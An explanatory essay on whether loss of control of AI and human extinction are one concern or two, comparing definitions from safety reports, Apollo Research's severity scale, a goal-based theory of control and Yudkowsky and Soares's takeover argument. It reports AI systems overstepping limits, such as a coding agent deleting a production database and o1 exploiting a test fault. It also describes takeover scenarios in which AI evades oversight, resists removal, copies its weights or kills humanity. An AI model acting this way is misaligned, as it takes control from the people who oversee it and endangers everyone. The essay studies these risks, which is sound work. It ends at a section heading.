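# Loss of control and human extinction from AI: one concern or two

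## What loss of control, takeover, disempowerment and extinction mean

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to be about either people permanently losing control of AI systems or humans dying out. Many writers switch between the two as if they were a single concern. They might be, or one might lead to the other, or they might be separate problems that call for different work. Much of the disagreement depends on what the words mean.

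The worry about losing control of machines is as old as computer science. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the evidence to which 96 experts contributed, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Turing mentioned it once, in a piece published after his death, and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in the novel never take control.

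Two public statements in 2023 brought both worries to a much larger audience. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, which called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk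 of extinction from technology* (2023) referred back to the open letter when introducing the statement, and presented it as a second alarm from people in the same field.

The two groups' warnings, taken literally, were about different things. The word "extinction" does not appear in the March letter. The signatories came closest when they asked about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They asked about control alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They feared losing control of civilization, which is broader than losing control of a machine and partly political.

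The May sentence, by contrast, gives an outcome but no cause, so people who feared rogue AI and people who feared terrorists using AI could both sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, listed "disempowerment" as an immediate risk, alongside malicious use and misinformation, and spoke separately of the danger that future AIs might pose to human existence. Later readers still connected the sentence to control. Bengio wrote that loss of control was among the concerns behind it, and *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) quoted it in a passage on how widely experts disagree about loss of control.

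### The basic terms

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside effective human direction. Experts disagree about whether the loss has to be irreversible to count.

Misalignment and misuse are different causes of harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bengio gives an example from a video game in which researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, and the system does what they want.

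Misalignment matters for control because an overseer who can interfere with a system can stop it from reaching its goal, whatever that goal is. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to evade its overseer. One researcher illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Mathematical models support this intuition, but Bengio cautions that real systems may not have clearly defined goals, and that some of the main models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely.

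An AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Most takeover scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Human disempowerment is a broader term for humanity no longer having meaningful influence over its future, whether or not people survive. It could happen suddenly through a takeover, or slowly through delegation and competition without any seizure of power, as in gradual disempowerment.

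Human extinction means that every human is dead. A catastrophe that left ten thousand survivors would not be extinction, and neither would a takeover after which the machines kept a human population alive on a reserve.

Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, a permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people remained alive.

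Bostrom defines existential catastrophe in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include AI systems built on Earth. If such systems replaced humanity and went on to build something of great value, every human would be dead, but it would be unclear whether an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense had occurred. Ord's definition refers to humanity, though he lets the word cover new kinds of moral agents that people might create. Some people do believe that replacement by AI could be acceptable. Bengio quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who thinks that AI could displace humans from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

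Lock-in is an event whose effects on the long-run future cannot be undone. Extinction is the clearest example, but an irreversible loss of control would also qualify, even if nobody died.

### How expert bodies define loss of control

In the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Control is lost when one or more general-purpose systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". An AI system that carries out a terrorist's orders is still under someone's control, so by this definition it is a case of malicious use rather than loss of control.

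The same edition distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. In active loss of control, a system undermines oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. A person may or may not have designed or instructed the system to do this. Researchers have focused mostly on active cases that nobody intended.

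A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the phrase about systems outside anyone's control but replaced "no clear path" with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose engineers could stop a rogue system by shutting down most of the world's data centres for a month. They would have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one, so the case fits the 2026 definition and arguably falls outside the 2025 one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the newer wording because it limits emergency response to the gravest scenarios, and bases its response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

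The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities from a scientific meeting in April 2025, with participants from 11 countries. In it, Tegmark and colleagues used the Safety Report's phrase "no clear path" and applied it to advanced systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Like the report, they included both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, kept the definition almost word for word but dropped the reference to AGI. They added that control might also be lost if people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or if AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The 2025 edition quoted the extinction statement in this section,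 but the 2026 edition does not. It instead describes a more modest outcome in which AI systems become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", and an invasive species can be impossible to remove without killing its hosts.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, used "loss of control" more loosely. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants in Shanghai in July 2025, including Hinton, urged international cooperation to keep advanced systems controllable and aligned with human intentions and values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places the Shanghai statement among the sources that understand the term simply as humans losing control over AI systems. According to the magazine Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a statement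 from the series' Venice meeting a year earlier said that "loss of human control or malicious use" could bring catastrophe for all of humanity, treating the two as separate possible causes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also objects that this literature seldom explains what control is or who had it. It argues that disruption alone can make humans lose control, without any AI gaining it. For example, if malfunctioning AI systems brought down power, payments and communications together, governments might be unable to govern even though no AI had replaced them. This is closer to the loss of control over civilization in the 2023 letter than to the Safety Report's definition, which concerns control over particular AI systems.

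None of the definitions in the two Safety Reports or the two Singapore documents mentions deaths, which come up when the writers discuss consequences. Bengio reports that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but says the consequences would not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, and the internet still works. He also says researchers have described the pathways from lost control to catastrophe only in general terms, which is a considerable gap in the argument for treating loss of control and extinction as one concern.

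Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 edition that the severity of an outcome depends on where people deploy the system, in particular on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what resources the system can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take. An AI system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another machine, which a customer service chatbot could not do. On this view, the same misaligned model might cause a nuisance in one setting and a disaster in another.

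*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says that losing control, even when it is impossible to regain, "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe". It considers a less than ideal future more likely, ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and says this future will last indefinitely. Yet the paper's main text describes the definition as limited to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. The two statements are compatible if "risk" has its ordinary meaning, since an event can endanger everyone without killing anyone.

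### Three senses of "the same concern"

Loss of control and extinction are different events by definition, so they are not one concern in that sense. An AI system that spread like a virus and could not be removed would meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control even if nobody died.

A more defensible claim is that loss of control leads to extinction. Bengio mentions the analogy behind this claim, that human control over the environment has threatened other species. But people could lose control without going extinct, so anyone who argues this way needs to explain what happens between the two, and why systems that nobody controls would go on to kill everyone.

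Loss of control and extinction can also be seen as degrees on one scale, with minor, recoverable lapses at the bottom and extinction at the top. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed a taxonomy of this kind. Such a scale ranks outcomes by severity but does not show whether small ones turn into large ones. Earthquakes of magnitude 4 and magnitude 9 are on the same scale, for example, but the smaller seldom grows into the larger. If the stages view is right, an AI incident in which people regain control within a day may be the beginning of something worse, whereas a scale of degrees only ranks it as milder than other outcomes.

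### Four combinations and a formula

Since control can be lost or kept, and humans can survive or die out, there are four combinations. All four are conceivable:

| | Humans survive | Humans die out |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control of AI | A hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and the staff can switch it off | A group orders an obedient AI system to design a pathogen, releases it, and everyone dies |
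| People lose control of AI | Copies of an AI system spread across the internet, nobody can remove them, and life goes on | Misaligned AI systems seize power and kill everyone |

Human extinction always ends human control in a trivial sense, because dead people control nothing. The idea of extinction without loss of control therefore makes sense only if "losing control" refers to something that happens before the extinction and apart from it. That did not happen in the pathogen case, where the AI system did what its users told it to do until they died. Bengio makes the more general point that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, through malicious use or through a whole economy's dependence on a few systems that might fail together.

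An existential catastrophe, by Ord's definition, could happen even if people kept control of AI and humanity survived. For example, a dictator with perfectly obedient AI could make his rule permanent.

Probability theory ties the four combinations together:

P(E) = P(L) × P(E|L) + P(not L) × P(E|not L)

P stands for probability. E is the event that AI causes human extinction within a stated period, such as this century. L is the event that people permanently lose control of AI within the same period and before any extinction. "Not L" is the event that they do not, so P(not L) = 1 − P(L). P(E|L), the conditional extinction probability, is the chance that AI causes human extinction given that people permanently lose control of it. P(E|not L) is the chance that AI causes extinction given that they do not, most obviously through misuse.

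Suppose, for illustration, that P(L) is 0.10, P(E|L) is 0.30 and P(E|not L) is 0.01. Scenarios with loss of control then contribute 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 to the probability of extinction, and scenarios without it contribute 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, for a total of 0.039, or 3.9%. If better safety work halved P(L) to 0.05 and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 2.45%. In general, each percentage point taken off P(L) lowers P(E) by P(E|L) − P(E|not L) percentage points, which is 0.29 in this example. If the two conditional probabilities were equal, keeping control would not reduce the risk of extinction, though it could still be valuable for other reasons.

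The three senses of "the same concern" imply different values for the terms in the formula. If loss of control and extinction were the same event, P(E|L) would be 1, P(E|not L) would be 0, and P(E) would equal P(L). On the stages view, P(E|L) is an open empirical question, and the whole dispute may be about how large it is. If extinction is treated as the highest degree of lost control on a scale, P(E|not L) is 0 by definition. Anyone who uses such a scale must either count the pathogen case as a loss of control or leave it out.

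Two forecasters with the same beliefs about AI can give different probabilities if they define loss of control differently. Suppose a second forecaster shares all the beliefs in the example but also counts some milder cases as loss of control, such as the AI system that spreads like a virus. These cases have another 0.10 chance of happening and are no deadlier than a world in which people stay in control. Her P(L) is therefore 0.20, and her P(E|L) is (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.01) ÷ 0.20, or 15.5%, about half the first forecaster's 30%. Both forecasters still put the chance of extinction at 3.9%.

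## Apollo Research's scale, with extinction as its top degree

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research's report for policymakers, sets out a detailed taxonomy that tries to rank small AI failures, large disasters and human extinction as degrees of the same thing. Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels were writing loss of control into their rules without a shared definition, and the Apollo team worried that officials might raise the alarm over trivial faults or miss the early signs of something serious.

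### How Apollo built the scale

To see what researchers have in mind when they describe a loss of control in detail, the team searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios explaining how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, including the Safety Report's. Only 12 of the 40 described the outcome precisely enough for the team to estimate its cost.

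The scale has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting whatever it has already set off. Interrupting the harm doesn't require repairing the damage already done.

Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both axes. They reason that a disaster costs more if it hurts more people or lasts longer. About half of their costs come from published estimates for similar events, and the rest are their own rough calculations. Their figure for extinction is $543.5 trillion, a little under five years of world economic output. It is the average of $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world, and $600 trillion, an estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000.

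They then converted dollars into points:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The table shows the 12 scenarios with their scores under this formula. Four of them end in extinction and share the last row.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
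|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals billions from banks | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems that manage power grids cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Military AI systems escalate a US–China conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A cybersecurity system locks people out of vital services | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
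| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humans die out (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

### Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control

Two thresholds divide the scale into three degrees. The lower threshold comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identified the threats that mattered most to the country. The assessment counted an earthquake or flood as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, and a cyberattack on data if it caused at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion,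 which gives a score of 62. The upper threshold is existential catastrophe, for which they found no published figure, so its position on their graph is only illustrative.

A Deviation falls below the lower threshold. It causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. In the paper's two real examples, a coding system deleted a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

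Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and that people can eventually contain, but with difficulty. In one scenario, organisations across the United States adopt an AI system to protect them from cyberattacks. In 2028 it starts to pursue perfect security, treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out. Operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow because the AI system is embedded in firmware and backups and resists removal. The team estimated the cost by imagining that Hurricane Sandy had hit the whole country as hard as it hit New York and New Jersey, and that Hurricane Maria had hit the whole country as hard as it hit Puerto Rico.

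Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The most explicit example is *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In mid-2030 an AI system decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons infect almost everyone unnoticed before the system triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

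None of the 12 scenarios is a Deviation, so the team infers that researchers do not use "loss of control" for events that small. But the team had selected works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that are unlikely to focus on small events such as a deleted database.

On this scale, extinction is the most severe and permanent form of loss of control, not a separate risk that loss of control might lead to. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction literally fits the Safety Report's phrase "no clear path to regaining control", because nobody would be left to regain it. If they are right, the two concerns are one, and work to prevent the most extreme loss of control is also work to prevent extinction. They still expect different degrees to call for different measures. For example, a Strict loss of control would affect every country even if it started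 in one, so governments have a reason to care how other countries manage their AI.

### The state of vulnerability

The scale only ranks outcomes, so the paper separately describes how society might drift into danger. Society reaches a "state of vulnerability" when an advanced AI system has, or could acquire without help, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

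People could cause this by putting AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure or military operations because their competitors are doing so. An AI system could also cause it, for instance by exploiting a security flaw to obtain resources that nobody meant it to have.

For now, developers and governments can reduce the danger by limiting where they deploy a system, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do. An AI system that answers someone's email, for example, does not need access to the whole internet, or permission to delete messages when it can archive them instead. But restrictions make a system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to gradually weaken them.

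Vulnerability alone does not cause a loss of control. The paper compares it to a powder keg, which needs a spark. That spark, or catalyst, could be misalignment or what the team calls pure malfunction, in which a system fails without pursuing any wrong aim. Users of two early GPT models found a harmless case of malfunction when they asked about a very rare string of letters and got an explanation of the word "distribute".

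Solving the alignment problem would therefore remove only one of the catalysts. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, and the risk changes whenever the system gets new abilities, new permissions or a new setting. The paper concludes that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that a vulnerable society will very likely lose control eventually. This might be delayed for a long time, a state the team calls suspended loss of control. During the delay, an AI system might be quietly accumulating resources, or safeguards might be holding it back, and people might not know which. At best, society could prolong the suspension indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

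Whether repeated risks make disaster nearly certain depends on how the odds change. Suppose each change in circumstances carries a 1% chance of a loss of control. Over 100 changes, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and over 300 changes, about 95%. But if safeguards improved so quickly that the chance halved with each change, the chance of ever losing control would stay below 2%.

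Stix and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle rather than estimating these odds. They argue that society should assume it is unsafe because nobody can show that it is safe. That may be a sensible rule for planning, but it is not evidence that a loss of control will happen.

The account also describes stages leading to loss of control, but none between loss of control and extinction. In this part of the paper, "loss of control" means the Bounded and Strict degrees together, so even if the argument succeeds, we would still not know whether to expect a disaster that humanity survives or extinction.

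### Problems with the scale

The team found it too difficult to put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both axes. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a straight diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and leave cases in which severity and persistence differ to future research.

The taxonomy has no category for the clearest example of losing control without going extinct, the AI system that spreads like a computer virus and does little harm. That system is too persistent to be a Deviation or a Bounded loss of control, and too mild to be a Strict one.

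The axes also make extinction look closer to other disasters than it is. The team assumed that the terrorists' biological weapons would cost about as much as COVID-19, so they score 89. It assumed that the highly lethal virus would kill between 25% and 35% of humanity, so it scores 96. Extinction scores 100, only four points more, although the virus would leave over five billion people alive. The paper calls its units arbitrary, but the choice matters a lot. On an ordinary dollar scale with the same top mark, the three events would score about 3, 22 and 99.

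The paper leaves out human disempowerment because the team considered its nature too uncertain. The top of the scale is supposed to be existential catastrophe, which includes permanent outcomes that people survive, but everybody dies in every scenario the team placed there.

Two of the four extinction scenarios are really arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and thinks extinction is the most likely form this would take. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, is more cautious and calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowerment. The team recorded both as extinction and gave them the full $543.5 trillion. This skips the question of whether disempowered humans would die out, which we need to answer to tell whether the two concerns are one.

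A third extinction scenario comes from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, both AI researchers, who imagine a web of automated companies that people can no longer steer. In the best case, people organise a shutdown and suffer decades of economic disruption. In the worst case, humanity dies out before it can coordinate a defence. The Apollo team plotted the first ending as Bounded and the second as Strict. People have lost control of the same system in both endings, but only in the first can they still act together to shut it down.

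Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, but this does not imply a conditional extinction probability of one in three, because writers choose how their scenarios end. The team also notes that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to estimate.

The paper offers little evidence that small events grow into large ones, though Stix and colleagues think a scenario could plausibly cascade from one degree to the next. They call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may not be able to tell when they lost it, and suggest that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". They list as open questions which Deviations these are and how anyone would recognise them. They also suspect that there may not be many ways to reach an extinction-level outcome. If so, most losses of control would never lead to extinction, however long they lasted.

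### Loss of control as a hazard

Safety engineering offers another way to relate loss of control to extinction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that engineers in safety-critical industries use to find out how complex systems fail. An analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes people want to prevent, and hazards, which are system states that can lead to them. Extinction is a loss, and in the more common view, loss of control is a hazard that can lead to it.

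Suppose a town's water supply depends on an AI system that nobody can direct any more. The town is in a hazardous state even while the water is clean. The engineers could try to regain control, or build a second supply so that a failure would not hurt anyone. A severity scale measures only harm, so the situation would rate very low on it until people fell ill.

This approach treats loss of control and extinction as separate things that a chain of causes might connect. Barrett and colleagues think losing control of the most advanced AI creates pathways to existential risk, for instance if the AI pursued its own goals by taking over critical systems or diverting essential resources. They also mention a rival view, that losing control is a psychological harm in itself and worth preventing regardless of what follows.

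Barrett and colleagues also disagree with the Apollo team about causes. Stix and colleagues at Apollo consider a loss of control implausible without a malfunction, a category in which they include misalignment. Barrett and colleagues hold that AI systems could become hazardous collectively because of how they interact, even if each one worked exactly as its developers trained it to. In that case, checking each system for faults would not be enough.

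### Control as the ability to set and achieve goals

Apollo's taxonomy classifies losses of control without defining control. In June 2026, Ze Shen Chin and three co-authors published *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (revised in July), which proposes that people are in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest player does not control a lottery, because they cannot reliably win it.

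The definition is about whether people can get what they want, which may or may not require commanding an AI system. The paper sets out four conditions for being in control. One of its examples is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive cheaply and on time.

The company must first be able to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road, the company might send the parcels another way, or cancel the delivery if every alternative costs too much.

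It also needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. For example, it might detect late deliveries, decide that drivers need more encouragement, and offer a bonus for punctuality.

The third condition is requisite variety, a term from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A system has requisite variety if it has enough capacity and enough different responses to cope with whatever happens in its environment. A heating system that keeps a room warm in ordinary weather but not in a blizzard lacks it.

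Finally, the goals of the company's parts must be sufficiently aligned with its own. The drivers need to aim to reach the right addresses at the right times. One of them can also want to learn the guitar, as long as he practises outside working hours.

Now suppose someone uses AI to flood the company with thousands of fake orders a day. The managers still have the same goals, the control loop still runs and the drivers are still loyal. But the staff cannot sort real orders from fake ones quickly enough, so trucks go to empty houses and real parcels arrive late. The company has lost control because it no longer has requisite variety, even though no AI system has gained control of it or disobeyed anyone.

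*Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives similar real examples, such as courts and academic journals that receive large numbers of AI-generated fakes. It also cites an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, and AI that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands for benefit fraud. By this definition, people are already losing control to AI that is far less capable than a superintelligence.

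These losses are limited because control has levels. A driver who hits heavy traffic on the way to the airport may lose control of her route but still catch her plane. If she misses it, she can book a later flight and save most of the holiday. But a small failure can ruin the whole trip if she refuses to change her route.

The question "Have humans lost control?" is also incomplete until we say which humans and which goal. In the paper, f(g, s) = yes means that a system s can reliably achieve a plausible goal g. Someone is in control of a goal if they have at least one such system, so they may be in control of one goal but not another.

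People could therefore stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. The AI system that spreads like a virus might be a similar case. Nobody could remove it, but if hospitals, banks and governments kept working, people would still be achieving most of their goals.

Extinction counts as a complete loss of control in this theory, because people who no longer exist cannot set goals. The paper's example is a truck driver who dies in a crash. The theory also includes a patient in a coma, who cannot set goals but may recover, so complete loss of control is possible without death. If humanity survived but had no influence over its future, it would also have lost control of almost everything that matters to it, so the theory covers the disempowerment that Apollo's scale leaves out.

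The theory also covers extinction through misuse. In the pathogen case, the group giving the orders achieves its goal, but the rest of humanity loses control of its own survival. Stix and colleagues would probably not count this as a loss of control, because nothing malfunctioned. In the broader theory, any extinction humanity did not choose involves a loss of human control, even if people never lost control of an AI system.

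But such a broad concept is little help in estimating the chance of extinction. If L in the earlier formula meant that some people somewhere had lost control of something because of AI, L would already have happened. P(L) would be 1, and P(E|L) would equal P(E). To be informative, L would have to refer to humanity as a whole and to a goal as basic as survival or self-government.

Humanity as a whole may never have had control in this sense. Some critics argue similarly that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* allows a group to have goals that nobody explicitly set, as mathematicians collectively pursue new theorems though nobody told the whole field to. Survival might be such a goal for humanity. But mathematicians broadly agree on what they are trying to do, whereas governments that all want humanity to survive may still race each other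 to build the systems that endanger it.

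## Yudkowsky and Soares: why an AI takeover would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would take over and kill everyone. On this view, a race between governments to build the most capable AI could leave everyone dead, whichever government won. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the probability of extinction after such a takeover is close to 1, and loss of control and extinction are one concern in practice.

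Soares addresses the second half of the claim separately in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. He asks why an AI that could do as it liked and had nothing against us would bother to kill us.

### The argument from indifference and resources

The argument has four premises:

1. The AI's aims do not include human welfare.
2. More matter and energy would help with almost any aim.
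3. Humans use matter and energy, and they could build a rival AI.
4. A superintelligence is able to remove them.

If all four are true, a superintelligence has a reason to remove humans, the means to do it and no reason to hold back.

The first premise requires only that the AI be indifferent to people. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The number of horses fell sharply when people bought cars, even though people did not hate horses, and Soares points out that the remaining ones are alive because some people enjoy having them around. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, lists two points that Yudkowsky and Soares often return to: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

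In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could probably do more with Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in exchange for it, so trade would probably not give it a reason to spare them. A country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the efficient country needs 26 hours of work and the inefficient one needs 50. If the efficient country makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it leaves out whether the efficient country would gain even more by taking the other's land.

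The second premise is about how much an AI would want. Extra energy could let it think faster or build more. Soares adds that the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that set off sooner would reach more of them.

An easygoing AI might settle for less than all the available energy, but Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a piece of software and steal a secret text. A fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model found a second fault, used it to start the software, and had the software print the text. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training AI to solve hard problems makes it tenacious. That may well be true, but being tenacious at an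 assigned task is different from wanting all the available energy.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between mining the asteroids and using Earth's resources. It would use up the living matter on Earth as long as this yielded more energy than it took to collect. Even if it left living things alone, it might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented at length on the post, thinks it more likely that the by-products of very rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate.

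Humans might also be a threat to the AI, because if they had built one superintelligence, they could build another. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them. Two commenters on his post disagreed. One suggested that the AI could destroy human technology instead, since eight billion people living like cavemen would not build a rival any time soon, though most of them need global supply chains to survive. The other thought that an advanced AI society would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

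Soares largely takes the fourth premise for granted. The physical means of killing everyone are a separate question, which the research organisation RAND has studied.

### Which premises lead from takeover to extinction

Each premise has a weaker version that is enough for a takeover and a stronger version that the argument needs for extinction.

| Premise | Enough for a takeover | Needed for extinction |
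|---|---|---|
| The AI's aims | They conflict with what people want | They give people's survival too little weight to affect what the AI does |
| Matter and energy | More would help, so power is worth having | Even the little that people need is worth taking |
| Humans | People could switch the AI off or build a rival | People are still in the way, or still dangerous, after they have lost power |
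| Ability | The AI can overcome human resistance | The AI can kill every last person |

Suppose an AI's goal is to carry out as many calculations as possible. It needs data centres and power stations, and the people who run them might switch it off, so it has a reason to seize power. Once it has seized power, nobody can stop it. Whether it then kills everyone depends on whether it would take the last few power stations or leave them for people.

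An AI that cares nothing for humans would have reason enough to kill them if it gained anything by doing so. If it cares slightly, its choice depends on how large the gain is. The step from takeover to extinction therefore depends mainly on the strong version of the first premise, that the AI will not care about humans at all. Soares agrees that this is a key step. He told his critics several times that his post was only about an AI that is utterly indifferent to us, and that he had not tried to prove in it that AI would be indifferent.

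### The cost of sparing humanity

The main objection is that a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by killing everyone. Christiano guesses that it would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources. Sparing people would reduce its resources mainly by delaying it, because it would have to hold back its industry to keep Earth livable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. An AI that spread through space might keep expanding for billions of years, and a month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

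Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has estimated how many people would die after an AI takeover, also thinks delay would be the main drawback for AIs of preserving Earth. He thinks preserving it would probably mean giving up less than one billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecked the planet would take even fewer resources.

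The philosopher William MacAskill says that present civilisation needs about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that humanity could survive on a tiny fraction of that. He was commenting on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), a post about people who give great moral weight to the far future.

Yudkowsky's own figure is also tiny. He calculates that leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could reach Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. This is thousands of times MacAskill's figure, because Earth receives far more sunlight than people use.

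So both sides think that sparing humanity would take a very small share of an AI's resources, but they disagree about whether an AI would give it up. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, but he will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Christiano considers humanity as a whole, puts a trillionth of its resources at $100 a year, and points out that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure do not exist.

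The two comparisons are compatible, since rich people refuse most requests and still give money to causes they like. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault handed out $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things, out of far more possible ones. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans would be safe merely because the solar system is large, but a weaker one to Christiano, who does not think an AI would choose at random. We would be the civilisation that created it, and it would have dealt with us from the start.

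### Where a small motive could come from

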